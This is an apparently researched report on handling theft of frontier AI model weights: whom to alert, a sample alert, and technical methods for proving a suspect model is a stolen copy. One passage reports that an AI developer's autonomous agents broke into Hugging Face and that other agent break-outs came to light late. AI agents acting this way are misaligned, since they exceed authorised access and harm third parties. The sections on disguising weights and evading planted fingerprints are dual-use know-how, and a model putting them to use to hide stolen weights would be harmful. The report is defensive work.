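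The nearest substitute is a private agreement between developers. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A weight theft would fall under all three categories, and the members include the three largest American cloud companies, which could also look for the stolen copy. But xAI and the Chinese developers weren't members at the time, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share or how quickly.

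The White House's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the group. Experts told him that without CISA's help, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of essential services. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, described a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres, which would give AI companies access to a range of federal services. Until the government settles who is responsible, a developer would be wise to alert CISA directly rather than rely on another agency to pass the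 message along.

The channel for reporting software flaws is better developed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found by AI models, removes duplicates, and sends the valid ones to software makers through VINCE, the platform CISA already used to pass on such reports. This suits a developer whose model has been stolen and who might suddenly have hundreds of flaws to report to dozens of companies. CISA presents Gold Eagle as an additional channel, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The developer can therefore still report the most serious flaws directly to the software makers.

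Britain divides the work similarly. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes reports of serious cyber incidents, and AISI tests models. If AISI has already tested the stolen model, it can quickly tell British officials how it compares with others. An American developer therefore has good reason to call both on the day it calls CAISI.

### What warnings achieved in two older thefts

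The closest well-documented cases of such warnings followed thefts of hacking tools, not of model weights.

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the NSA. The stolen tools included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and let an attacker take over a computer without its user doing anything. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, the Washington Post reported. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

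The warning to Microsoft led to a fix a month before the exploit became public, but 59 days after the fix came out, many organisations still hadn't installed it. Some ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, and it released a public fix for those only after the outbreak began. Most of the victims ran Windows 7 and could have installed the March fix for free. Microsoft had rated the flaw critical in March but hadn't told customers that thieves had a working exploit. Hospitals might have installed the fix sooner if they had known, though many organisations still hadn't installed it after the exploit had been public for four weeks in April and May.

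On 8 December 2020, the American security company FireEye announced the theft of the tools it used to imitate attackers when testing clients' defences. It published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly detection rules that other companies could load into their own security software. It also listed 16 known flaws that clients should fix first to limit what the tools could do. None of the tools relied on an undiscovered flaw, and FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used them. CISA passed on the warning the same day.

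FireEye also kept investigating how the intruders had got in, and traced them to a tampered update of network-management software from another company, SolarWinds. It made that public on 13 December, within a week of its first announcement. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the intruders had also used it to get into US government departments. A developer that has lost its weights should take seriously the possibility that its intruder also came through a supplier that other laboratories use.

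A warning about stolen weights is harder to act on than one about EternalBlue or FireEye's tools. EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which one company could fix, but a stolen model can search for new flaws, including in software released after the warning. FireEye could write detection rules because its tools contained recognisable code that would turn up on a victim's machine. A stolen model stays on the holder's machines and can write different code for each attack, so it is hardly possible to write a rule that recognises all of it. The NSA also knew exactly what EternalBlue did, whereas a developer has only its tests, which may understate what the model can do.

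FireEye's list of 16 flaws does carry over. A developer can use its own copy of the model to find which flaws it exploits most reliably, and tell everyone to fix those first. WannaCry suggests that the developer should also warn the organisations that run the software and explain why the fixes are urgent.

### How AI companies and agencies warned others in 2026

The most detailed official warning so far about the loss of AI capabilities concerns distillation. The NSA, FBI and CISA published it on 8 September 2026, though by their account the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024. A White House memo had raised the problem publicly in April. In that memo, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also promised that the government would share information with AI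 companies and help them coordinate. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that in June he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Companies and agencies may have exchanged details privately before September, but a smaller AI company outside those conversations had to wait for the public warning.

In that version, the agencies listed the models each Chinese company had targeted and signs of abuse that a provider could search for the same day, such as groups of accounts with similar payment details or new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two days later WaterISAC, the water utilities' information-sharing centre, passed the warning to its members. Its note, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale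 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the subject is outside the sector's usual concerns and suggests asking AI suppliers how they detect account abuse. A good relay adds a short note like this, because a utility's engineers would otherwise have to work out for themselves whether the warning requires them to do anything.

The agencies also called for model providers, cloud companies and the services that resell access to share information. SecureWorld objected that the agencies didn't name anyone to organise this or say what legal protection the companies would need, and that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for it. The last point is slightly overstated, given the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but the Forum doesn't include the resellers. Sharing would also have to be fast. MiniMax, one of the accused companies, redirected its traffic to a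 new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a list of suspicious accounts that took a week to circulate would mostly contain abandoned accounts.

The agencies' wording on blame is a useful model for anyone writing an alert. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this stops short of claiming that the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusation as an attack on China's AI development. A developer that claimed more than it knew about who had its weights would invite a similar denial and have less evidence to answer it.

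The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides the best recent record of who told whom after an attack, though it wasn't a theft of a closed model. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's August technical report. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

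Hugging Face, the victim, issued a public warning within three days of the attack. OpenAI, the company responsible, took about eight days to admit it. Hugging Face's notice came before OpenAI's discovery and may have prompted it, which is a good argument for publishing before the investigation is complete.

OpenAI and Hugging Face first gave different accounts of the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face traced the entry to a malicious dataset, whereas OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI didn't name the vulnerable software, so others running it knew that a flaw existed but not whether it affected them. There can be good reasons to withhold the name until a fix is ready, but the software's maker should at least know about the flaw, and an alert should state whether it does. OpenAI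 later gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models so that safety filters would no longer block Hugging Face's investigators.

OpenAI and other AI companies later disclosed further break-outs by their agents, often weeks or months after the event and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, CNA reports. A theft of weights would be easier to keep quiet, because most of the evidence is on the developer's own systems, whereas a break-out leaves traces on somebody else's. Federal rules weren't much help in 2026, since the Trump administration's framework for advanced models had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

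### A sample alert

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, has confirmed that the weights of its newest model, Alder 4, were stolen. Its alert to other frontier developers might contain the following.

| Field | Sample text |
|---|---|
| What was taken | The complete weights of Alder 4 after safety training (1,000 GB), the tokenizer and the serving code. Alder has found no sign that the intruder reached its classifiers or earlier checkpoints. |
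| When | The intruder copied the files between 3 and 6 March. Alder noticed on 20 March and confirmed the theft on 22 March. |
| Worst-case capability | Without refusals and after further training on a budget of $50,000, Alder 4 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. The best open-weight model, with the same training, completed none. In biology Alder 4 did no better than open-weight models. |
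| Intruder indicators | The intruder used a contractor's stolen login from three internet addresses (attached), installed a remote-access program (file hash attached), and sent the weights out at night in pieces of 5 GB. |
| Fingerprints to look for | File hashes attached. Send suspicious files or model answers to the contact below, and Alder will test them within four hours. |
| Confidence | High that a complete copy left the network, since the transfer records match the size of the files. Low on who has it. No evidence yet of use or sale. |
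| Handling rules | TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Share only inside your organisation, with people who need the information to protect it. Don't upload the attachments to public scanning services. |
| Requested action | Search logs back to 1 January for the indicators. Reply even if you find nothing. Alder will send an update on 25 March. |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Recipients can use hashes to search for exact copies of the weights without having the weights, but any change to a file changes its hash, so altered copies will not match. Alder therefore offers to test suspicious models itself, using other marks that it keeps secret.

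Other developers can use the dates to decide how far back to search. The dates show that Alder took 17 days to notice the transfer, which suggests that other developers' alarms may miss the same method. Developers can also work out that, with a seven-month exposure window, the model's advantage would last until about 3 October.

In the capability field, the comparison with an open-weight model matters most. A bare statement that "Alder 4 can attack company networks" would alarm readers without helping them decide what to do. The alert also gives the test budget, so that readers know nobody has tested what a state could do with far more money. NSA officials had a similar problem in December 2026, when they warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread,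 according to Daily Sabah. Readers learned how worried to be for the moment, but not what to look for.

Alder should rate its confidence in each claim in the alert separately, because it is sure that the weights were copied but knows almost nothing about the thief. A single label such as "moderate confidence" would mislead readers about both. Alder should also ask recipients to reply even if they find nothing, because silence could mean either that a company searched and found nothing or that nobody opened the message.

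### What to send to whom

The label on the sample comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which security teams use to mark how widely a message may be shared. RED restricts it to the named recipients. AMBER+STRICT allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, AMBER also allows sharing with its clients, GREEN with the wider security community, and CLEAR with anyone. The September distillation warning was marked CLEAR. The labels have no legal force, so a developer that needs a binding promise has to get a signed agreement, ideally before an incident.

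Each recipient should get the part it can act on. The timings below count from confirmation of the theft and are suggestions.

| Recipient | When | What to send | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and NSA, or their equivalents abroad | first hours | everything, including guesses about the thief | RED |
| Hosting companies on the intruder's route | first hours | server addresses and times, with a request to preserve records | RED |
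| CISA, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | first day | intruder indicators, and a summary of what the thief took | AMBER+STRICT |
| Other frontier developers | one to two days | the alert above, with or without the model's name | AMBER+STRICT |
| CAISI and AISI | first day, then as results arrive | worst-case tests, and supervised use of the version without refusals | AMBER+STRICT |
| Model hubs and large cloud companies | first week | file hashes and a contact who can test suspicious models | AMBER+STRICT |
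| Software makers | from the first week, as Alder finds flaws | each maker's own flaws, with a way to reproduce them | RED until a fix exists |
| Operators of essential services | when the first fixes are ready | which fixes to install first, and why they are urgent | GREEN |
| Customers and the public | as soon as Alder can tell them what to change | the theft, the model's worst known abilities, and advice on agents and payments | CLEAR |

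The institutes should test the version without refusals on Alder's machines, so Alder doesn't have to send out another copy. Hosting companies don't need to know what the files are. A night-shift abuse team may act faster on a message that describes them as "stolen company data" than on one about frontier AI.

Alder faces a difficult choice about which flaws to report to software makers first. If its search finds 300 flaws, it could report them all at once, but a small volunteer team that maintains a free software library may be able to fix only a few each week. Alder should start with the flaws the model exploits most reliably, and offer to write the fixes. It should also tell the makers that whoever holds the stolen weights may be running the same search. Many makers plan around the customary 90 days between a private report and publication, but the holder may find the flaws much sooner.

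### Reasons to hold back

Each additional recipient of an alert makes it more likely that whoever holds the stolen weights will learn that the developer knows about the theft. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the news, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 64% with fifty. A holder who thinks nobody has noticed may keep using the same servers and accounts, which gives investigators a chance to find the copy. After a leak, the holder can move the files, alter them to remove recognisable marks, or sell them while they're still worth something.

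The risk of tipping off the thieves is a good reason to keep the secret marks away from almost everyone and to stagger the messages, but not to delay sharing the intruder indicators. If the same group is inside another laboratory, a delay of a few days could let it steal a second model, and the police can usually name the server or account they want left undisturbed. FireEye published its countermeasures knowing that the thieves would read them too.

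Law enforcement may ask the developer not to discuss the theft, and a court can issue a secrecy order. In the United States, such orders normally forbid a company to reveal the government's demand for information, not the theft itself, but a cautious lawyer may advise against discussing the theft at all. The developer should ask the agency early to put in writing what it may tell other developers, software makers and customers, and the date the restriction ends. Legal deadlines run at the same time. A signatory of the EU code of practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, and a company listed in the United States has four business days to disclose an incident after judging it material.

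Companies worry about competition law whenever they exchange information with rivals. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Legis1 explains that the law shields them from antitrust claims and from liability for monitoring and sharing, and exempts what they share from public disclosure. The information it covers includes descriptions of the data an intruder took, so most of Alder's alert would probably qualify. The law doesn't protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. Alder can tell a rival how the intruder got in, but it should be careful about saying that it will delay its next model, and the companies shouldn't agree to delay theirs.

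A stopgap keeps the cyber threat-sharing law that provides this protection in force only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the law lapses, companies could still warn each other, but their lawyers would take longer to approve each message, and an alert can lose most of its value in a few days. A developer can reduce the risk of delay by having lawyers approve the wording of each field now, with blanks for the details.

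Fear of commercial harm is the reason for staying silent that a company is least likely to admit. Rivals can use the news to win its customers, and investors may sell their shares. FireEye's shares fell about 13% the day after it announced its breach but had more than recovered within two weeks, once it became clear how many other organisations the same intruders had reached. An AI company might not recover as quickly, because the stolen model would be its main product.

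An intermediary such as CISA or a sharing centre could make disclosure less damaging to the developer by sending the intruder indicators to other laboratories without naming it. The laboratories could search their logs without knowing the source. Anonymity is easier to keep among thousands of banks than among the handful of companies that train frontier models, whose security staff would probably soon guess the name. The arrangement also can't hide the theft from customers for long, because they need to know which model's agents to restrict.

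## Telling whether a model is the stolen one

A developer that has asked others to look out for its stolen model will eventually receive a suspect model to check. It might be a set of files from a model hub or a seized server, or a chatbot whose answers seem familiar. The developer can compare the weights in the files with its own, but it can only send prompts to the chatbot and read the answers, which usually gives weaker evidence.

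A fingerprint is a measurable property that identifies a model. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, so the developer can look for them even if it never prepared for a theft. Others are secret responses that the developer must train into the model before the theft.

### Hashes and shapes

Comparing file hashes takes minutes, but only an unaltered copy will match. Compressing a model or training it further changes billions of its weights, so a mismatch is very weak evidence that the model isn't the stolen one.

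The developer can next compare the shapes of the two models, meaning the number of layers, the size of each matrix and the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which the model files list. A full match with an unusual, unpublished design would be suspicious, but unrelated models can also have the same shape. OpenLLaMA, Baichuan, InternLM and Yi all have models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA-2, and *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses them as examples of unrelated models because their developers trained them independently. A model can also have a different shape from the one it was built from. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers because its developers extended a 32-layer model, and the detection tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reported no match because the layer counts differed.

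### Comparing the weights

The simplest comparison treats each model's weights as one very long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated lists score close to 0. For random lists of N numbers, the score typically strays from 0 by about 1/√N. With 500,000 numbers that is 0.0014, so a score of 0.9 could not plausibly be chance. Real weights aren't quite random, but unrelated models still score very low.

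In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with ten models that others had built from it. All ten had similarity scores above 0.99, even one whose makers had continued its pretraining in Chinese. Four independently trained models of the same size scored between 0.003 and 0.015. Pretraining apparently sets the direction of the weights, and later training barely changes it. When the researchers tried to push a copy's weights away from that direction during fine-tuning, its performance soon fell to the level of random guessing.

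A holder can disguise a copy much more easily by rearranging its weights. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so the holder can shuffle them, along with the weights attached to them, without changing any answer. The holder can also rescale weights that work in pairs, because passing a signal through weights of 2 and then 3 gives the same result as passing it through weights of 20 and then 0.3. Tan and colleagues' proposed defence for the live service uses the same kind of rearrangement. After these changes, a plain cosine comparison can miss a copy that gives exactly the same answers.

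HuRef solves this by comparing products of matrices in which the disguise cancels out. One product involves the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, which a model uses to decide which earlier words to pay attention to:

M = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

Here X holds the numbers that represent a chosen set of rare tokens, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If the holder multiplies W_Q by some matrix C and adjusts W_K so that the model still works, the product contains C followed by its inverse, which cancel. Shuffling the model's internal dimensions also changes X, but the effect of the shuffle cancels too. HuRef computes this product and two similar ones for the last two layers, then takes the cosine similarity of the results.

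Zeng, Wang and colleagues used this to find the correct parent of all 51 derived models they tested, from a list of 18 candidates. Among 28 independently trained models, the average similarity was 0.004. Heavy further training weakened the signal, but even a bilingual descendant of LLaMA-7B that scored only 0.83 was still far above that average. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) repeated the shuffling test on newer Qwen and Llama models. Shuffling degraded the plain comparison, while HuRef's measure stayed stable.

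A later method from the same laboratory copes better with heavy modification. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, worked out which disguises leave a model's behaviour intact, namely shuffling, flipping signs, rescaling and certain rotations. Their method reverses or ignores each one:

1. It lines up the two models' word embeddings, tables with one row of numbers per token. If the holder shuffled the columns or flipped their signs, a standard matching algorithm finds the best pairing.
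2. It applies that pairing to the query and key matrices in every layer.
3. It compares the matrices with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the rows of one matrix resemble each other in the same pattern as the rows of the other. Rotating or rescaling a matrix doesn't change that pattern.
4. It averages the scores over all layers.

AWM perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.000. AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. HuRef's AUC was 0.957, and REEF, which compares the models' internal activity on the same inputs, had an AUC of 0.778. The AWM comparison took under 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. AWM recognised models even after 5.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining, which is nearly three times what Meta used to train Llama 2 from scratch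 and more than most holders would use to hide a copy.

AWM's figures are more relevant here than the seemingly conflicting ones in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), in which HuRef and REEF both scored 100% on 48 derived models. That experiment tested which of several known parents a model came from. A developer with a suspect model has to decide whether it is related to its own at all, which is harder. The paper's own fingerprint also scored 100%, but it relies on the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. Whoever holds stolen weights will probably remove the refusals first, so this fingerprint is a risky choice here.

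### Compression, merging and deliberate disguise

Compression does little harm to weight comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral-7B with a compressed version that stores most weights in about four bits each. The compressed version had a similarity score of 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. At that level of compression, their method can't tell whether someone also lightly fine-tuned the model, but the developer mostly needs to know which model it came from.

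A merged model combines the weights of several models, usually by averaging them. If a merge is 36% one model, 34% another and 30% a third, its weights are close to that weighted average of the three models' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore estimate the proportions with a regression that forces them to add up to one. For a merge with those published proportions, they estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Their tool did not classify it as a merge, however, because two of the source models were nearly alike and the merging method had added noise.

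Merging probably does less to hide the origin of a stolen closed model than of a reused open one. The models people merge are usually fine-tunes of the same starting model, and nobody has published fine-tunes of a closed model. The thief would have to make other versions from the stolen copy, which would carry the same natural fingerprint, or steal a second model from the same family.

A more capable adversary can attack the fingerprint. Bin Adil and Aamir use four kinds of evidence, and shuffling or rotating the weights defeats three of them. The fourth still works because it relies on the matrices' singular values, which summarize how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. They treat a model that fails the direct comparisons but passes this one as suspicious, which makes sense because few honest developers would scramble their weights. They don't claim to catch someone who can retrain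 the model on a large scale, and they note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. A developer should therefore run several tests that rely on different properties.

Thakur and Khoury's test uses another such property and needs no data or test prompts. In many networks, each layer reads a running summary of the text, does some computation, and adds a correction to the summary. Multiplying a layer's output matrix by its input matrix cancels any shuffling or rescaling of the units in between. All trained models of this kind have a similar pattern along the diagonal of the result, which doesn't help tell them apart, so the test subtracts it and compares what is left layer by layer. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

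The test's results on language models come mainly from a 30-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about one thirty-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. It separated all of that model's descendants, including some with 70% of their weights removed, from unrelated models. It also sorted ten public models with LLaMA-2's design into three related and seven unrelated ones.

One way to set the threshold is to score the original against n independently trained models and count a suspect as related only if it scores higher than all of them. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 independent models, that limit is still 5%, and the owner of an unusual frontier model may not have 19 models of the same shape. In practice, the gap between scores of 0 and 1 is more convincing than the guarantee.

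A dispute in 2025 showed why a score needs comparison with unrelated models. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model. The test, described in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measures the spread of the weights in each layer and compares how that spread changes across the layers of each model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the score for days before someone showed that unrelated pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.7. The 0.927 is suspicious by comparison, but unrelated models already score high, and the test compares only a few dozen points for each type of matrix. A cosine similarity of 0.9 over half a million weights would be far stronger evidence.

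### When only the answers are visible

If the suspected copy is a commercial chatbot, the developer can send it prompts but doesn't know what instructions the operator has added, how randomly the service picks words, or whether someone has trained the model further.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model in the same configuration. The developer collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect and from its own copy. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is:

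MMD² = (average similarity between pairs of its own answers) + (average similarity between pairs of the suspect's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between one of each)

The similarity of two answers can be the number of positions where they have the same token. If the average similarity is 0.40 between answers from the first source, 0.42 between answers from the second, and 0.41 between answers from different sources, the result is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.41 = 0. If the average between different sources is only 0.25, the result is 0.32.

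To check whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the developer draws both sets from its own copy many times and recomputes the statistic each time. If only 2 of 1,000 simulated results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.002 and the suspect is almost certainly not the same model in the same configuration.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect model. For each prompt, the developer typically generates 100 answers from its own copy and ranks the suspect's answer among them by the probability its own model assigns to them. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Over 200 prompts, about 20 of the suspect's answers should rank in the lowest tenth, and 80 there would show a clear difference.

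Both tests are good at finding differences, but a stolen model can also differ from the original. If its holder fine-tunes it or adds a system prompt, its answers will change and it will fail the test. Passing is more informative, but with few samples a similar model could pass too.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the suspect descends from the original, even if it has since been modified. The developer counts how often the suspect's output matches its own model's, then does the same for a range of unrelated control models. To count as a descendant, the suspect has to match significantly more often than every control. Suppose it matches on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the best control matches on 450. The gap is 17 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, or nearly 8 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But if none of the controls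 was distilled from the developer's service, a suspect that was could be mistaken for a descendant.

*Stemma* (2026) also looks for models derived from the stolen one. The developer builds the test from its own model's next-token probabilities and needs only text from the suspect model. The method assumes that the operator doesn't detect, filter or alter the test questions, but a company running a stolen model might. Zeng, Chen and colleagues warn that methods of this type often fail after instruction training or even a simple change of system prompt.

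The developer gets a much stronger signature from services that return probabilities for the next token. A model's last step multiplies a short list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the short list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of scores the model can produce lies in a 4,000-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space. The developer can compute its model's slice from the weights. Taking logarithms of the suspect's probabilities recovers the suspect's scores, apart from a constant that is easy to remove. An exact copy's scores lie entirely inside the slice. A random list of scores would have only about 4% of its squared length there, though the share is probably higher for unrelated models because they learn similar word frequencies.

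Shuffling the model's internal dimensions doesn't move the slice, and light fine-tuning should move it only slightly. But the developer needs probabilities for thousands of tokens. Many services return only a handful or none, and an operator trying to hide a stolen model can stop returning them.

### Planted prompts and answers

A developer can plant a fingerprint by training its model to give a fixed answer to a secret prompt. Instructional Fingerprinting fine-tunes the model on a few such pairs. In the main set-up of *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), each prompt has 16 tokens and each answer has one. The answer is chosen from just outside the model's most probable next tokens, so the training changes the model less than an absurd answer would. To test a suspect model, the developer enters the secret prompt and checks whether the most probable next token is the planted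 answer.

Planted pairs can be checked through an ordinary chat service, but published results differ on how well they last. The table gives the share of planted answers that still appeared after the model was modified.

| Experiment | What happened to the model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, Wang and colleagues | 13 published descendants of LLaMA | 5% or 85%, depending on the version | not tested |
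| *A Behavioral Fingerprint* | 48 derived models from 6 families | 52% | 58% |
| *KinGuard* | two passes over up to 52,000 examples | unreliable | erased |
| *DNF* | two rounds of up to 5,000 examples each | 100% | 0% |

Chain & Hash is a similar method that uses a cryptographic hash to tie each prompt to its answer, and *DNF* appears to test it under the name HashChain. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) both found that fine-tuning destroys it. They got different results for Instructional Fingerprinting, perhaps because *KinGuard* trained on up to ten times as many examples. *KinGuard* also found that merging quickly erases both methods, while *DNF* found Instructional Fingerprinting much more durable. Both papers promote rival methods, so their researchers had little reason to tune these two carefully. The pairs in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) mostly survived both compression and fine-tuning,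 but its researchers were testing their own method.

*DNF* found that prompts made of rare tokens last longer, because ordinary use and training rarely include those tokens. But such prompts look strange, so an operator could easily filter them out. Prompts in ordinary English are harder to spot but easier to erase by accident. Using some of each would be sensible.

An operator could also rewrite customers' prompts before the model reads them. *KinGuard* simulated a mild version of this by deleting 5 or 10% of a prompt's characters, which made the older trigger-based methods much less effective. Someone who learns the secret prompts can train the model to stop giving the identifying responses, so it makes sense to test each suspect with only some of the prompts and hold back the rest.

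When the developer plants the pairs also matters. In the merging experiments, the other model never had the planted pairs, so merging diluted them. A thief who also took a checkpoint from before the planting could merge it with the stolen model to dilute the pairs in the same way, or could just use the checkpoint. Planting the pairs during pretraining would protect against this better than adding them at the end, though later safety training might then weaken them.

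A developer that planted nothing in its model before the theft can still use its own copy of the weights to search for strange prompts that happen to produce a particular answer, in the same way that attackers search for jailbreaks. A method called TRAP does this. Prompts that work on only one model are less useful to jailbreakers, but they can help identify a stolen copy. However, Zeng, Wang and colleagues found that TRAP's prompts got the expected answer only 12% of the time on average across the 13 LLaMA descendants. A developer could use TRAP to look for a lightly modified copy, but shouldn't rely on it.

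### How many matches are enough

Suppose the developer planted 20 pairs, and an unrelated model gives any one planted answer by chance 1% of the time. If each pair is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k matches is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from 20. For 5 matches it is 15,504, which gives a probability of 1.33 in a million. Adding the probabilities of 6 or more matches brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

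The chance of a false alarm is tiny for one suspect model but adds up in a large search. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. If the developer tests 3.27 million, to allow for growth since then, it should expect 4 or 5 false alarms.

A stricter threshold misses more real copies. The table assumes that each pair had a 50% chance of surviving whatever the holder did to the model, again independently of the others.

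| Matches required | Expected false alarms in 3.27 million | Share of real copies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 87% |

If the suspect model can be downloaded, 5 is a reasonable threshold because the developer can compare the weights of the few models that pass with its own and dismiss the false alarms in minutes. If the developer can see only the model's answers, it can't make that comparison, so 7 or 8 would be safer.

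The independence assumption is doubtful for both columns. Fine-tuning often seems to either preserve all the planted pairs or erase them all, as in the table of experiments above. If half of the copies kept all 20 pairs and the other half lost all 20, each pair would still survive with probability 50%, but every threshold would catch only 50% of copies. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, but adding different kinds of fingerprint would, because the same training is less likely to destroy them all.

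Chance matches can cluster too. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 has a habit, such as a fondness for certain words, that raises its chance of matching each pair from 1% to 10%. Among 3.27 million models, 3,270 would have the habit. About 4.3% of those would match 5 or more pairs, which makes roughly 140 false alarms instead of 4 or 5. Even requiring 8 matches would leave one or two. To check for this, the developer can try its pairs on a few thousand models it knows are unrelated and drop any pair whose answer turns up too often.

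### A copy or a distilled model

A distilled model can share the original's style and mistakes and perhaps refuse in similar words, so tests that measure only how closely the answers match may flag it as a descendant. The developer needs to distinguish distillation from theft because theft means its security failed, while distillation usually means someone misused its service.

Telling a stolen model from a distilled one is fairly easy with the suspect model's files. A distiller who trains a new model from scratch, or starts from somebody else's, gets weights with no connection to the original's. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that weight comparisons therefore can't detect distillation at all. Thakur and Khoury's test scored all nine distilled models in their experiments as unrelated to the original. Nine small models are thin evidence, but the theory is strong. Tong et al. found in *SeedPrints*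 that even the random numbers from which training starts leave a lasting mark on a model, which a distilled model with a different starting point should lack.

Some tests that use the weights still can't tell a stolen copy from a distilled model. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models shift their attention when a single word of the prompt changes, and it is meant to match a model with others distilled from it. This helps find imitators, but a match alone wouldn't show that anyone took the weights. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tries to detect distillation from the suspect model's weights alone. Its experiments used image models, so it isn't clear that the method works on language models.

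If the developer can read only the model's answers, planted pairs are the best evidence, because someone who distilled the original model without sending the secret prompts would have had little chance to copy the responses. The probability signature should also distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled model, since a distilled model has its own final matrix.

| Test | Needs | Stolen copy | Distilled model |
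|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | files | matches only if nobody changed the file | no match |
| Weight comparison (HuRef, AWM, Thakur and Khoury) | files | strong match | no match |
| Attention patterns (*AttnDiff*) | files | match | may match |
| Output equality (*Model Equality Testing*) | answers | matches if unmodified | probably no match |
| Output match rate against controls | answers | match | may match |
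| Probability signature | thousands of token probabilities | match | no match |
| Planted pairs | answers, and planting before the theft | matches if the pairs survived | probably no match |

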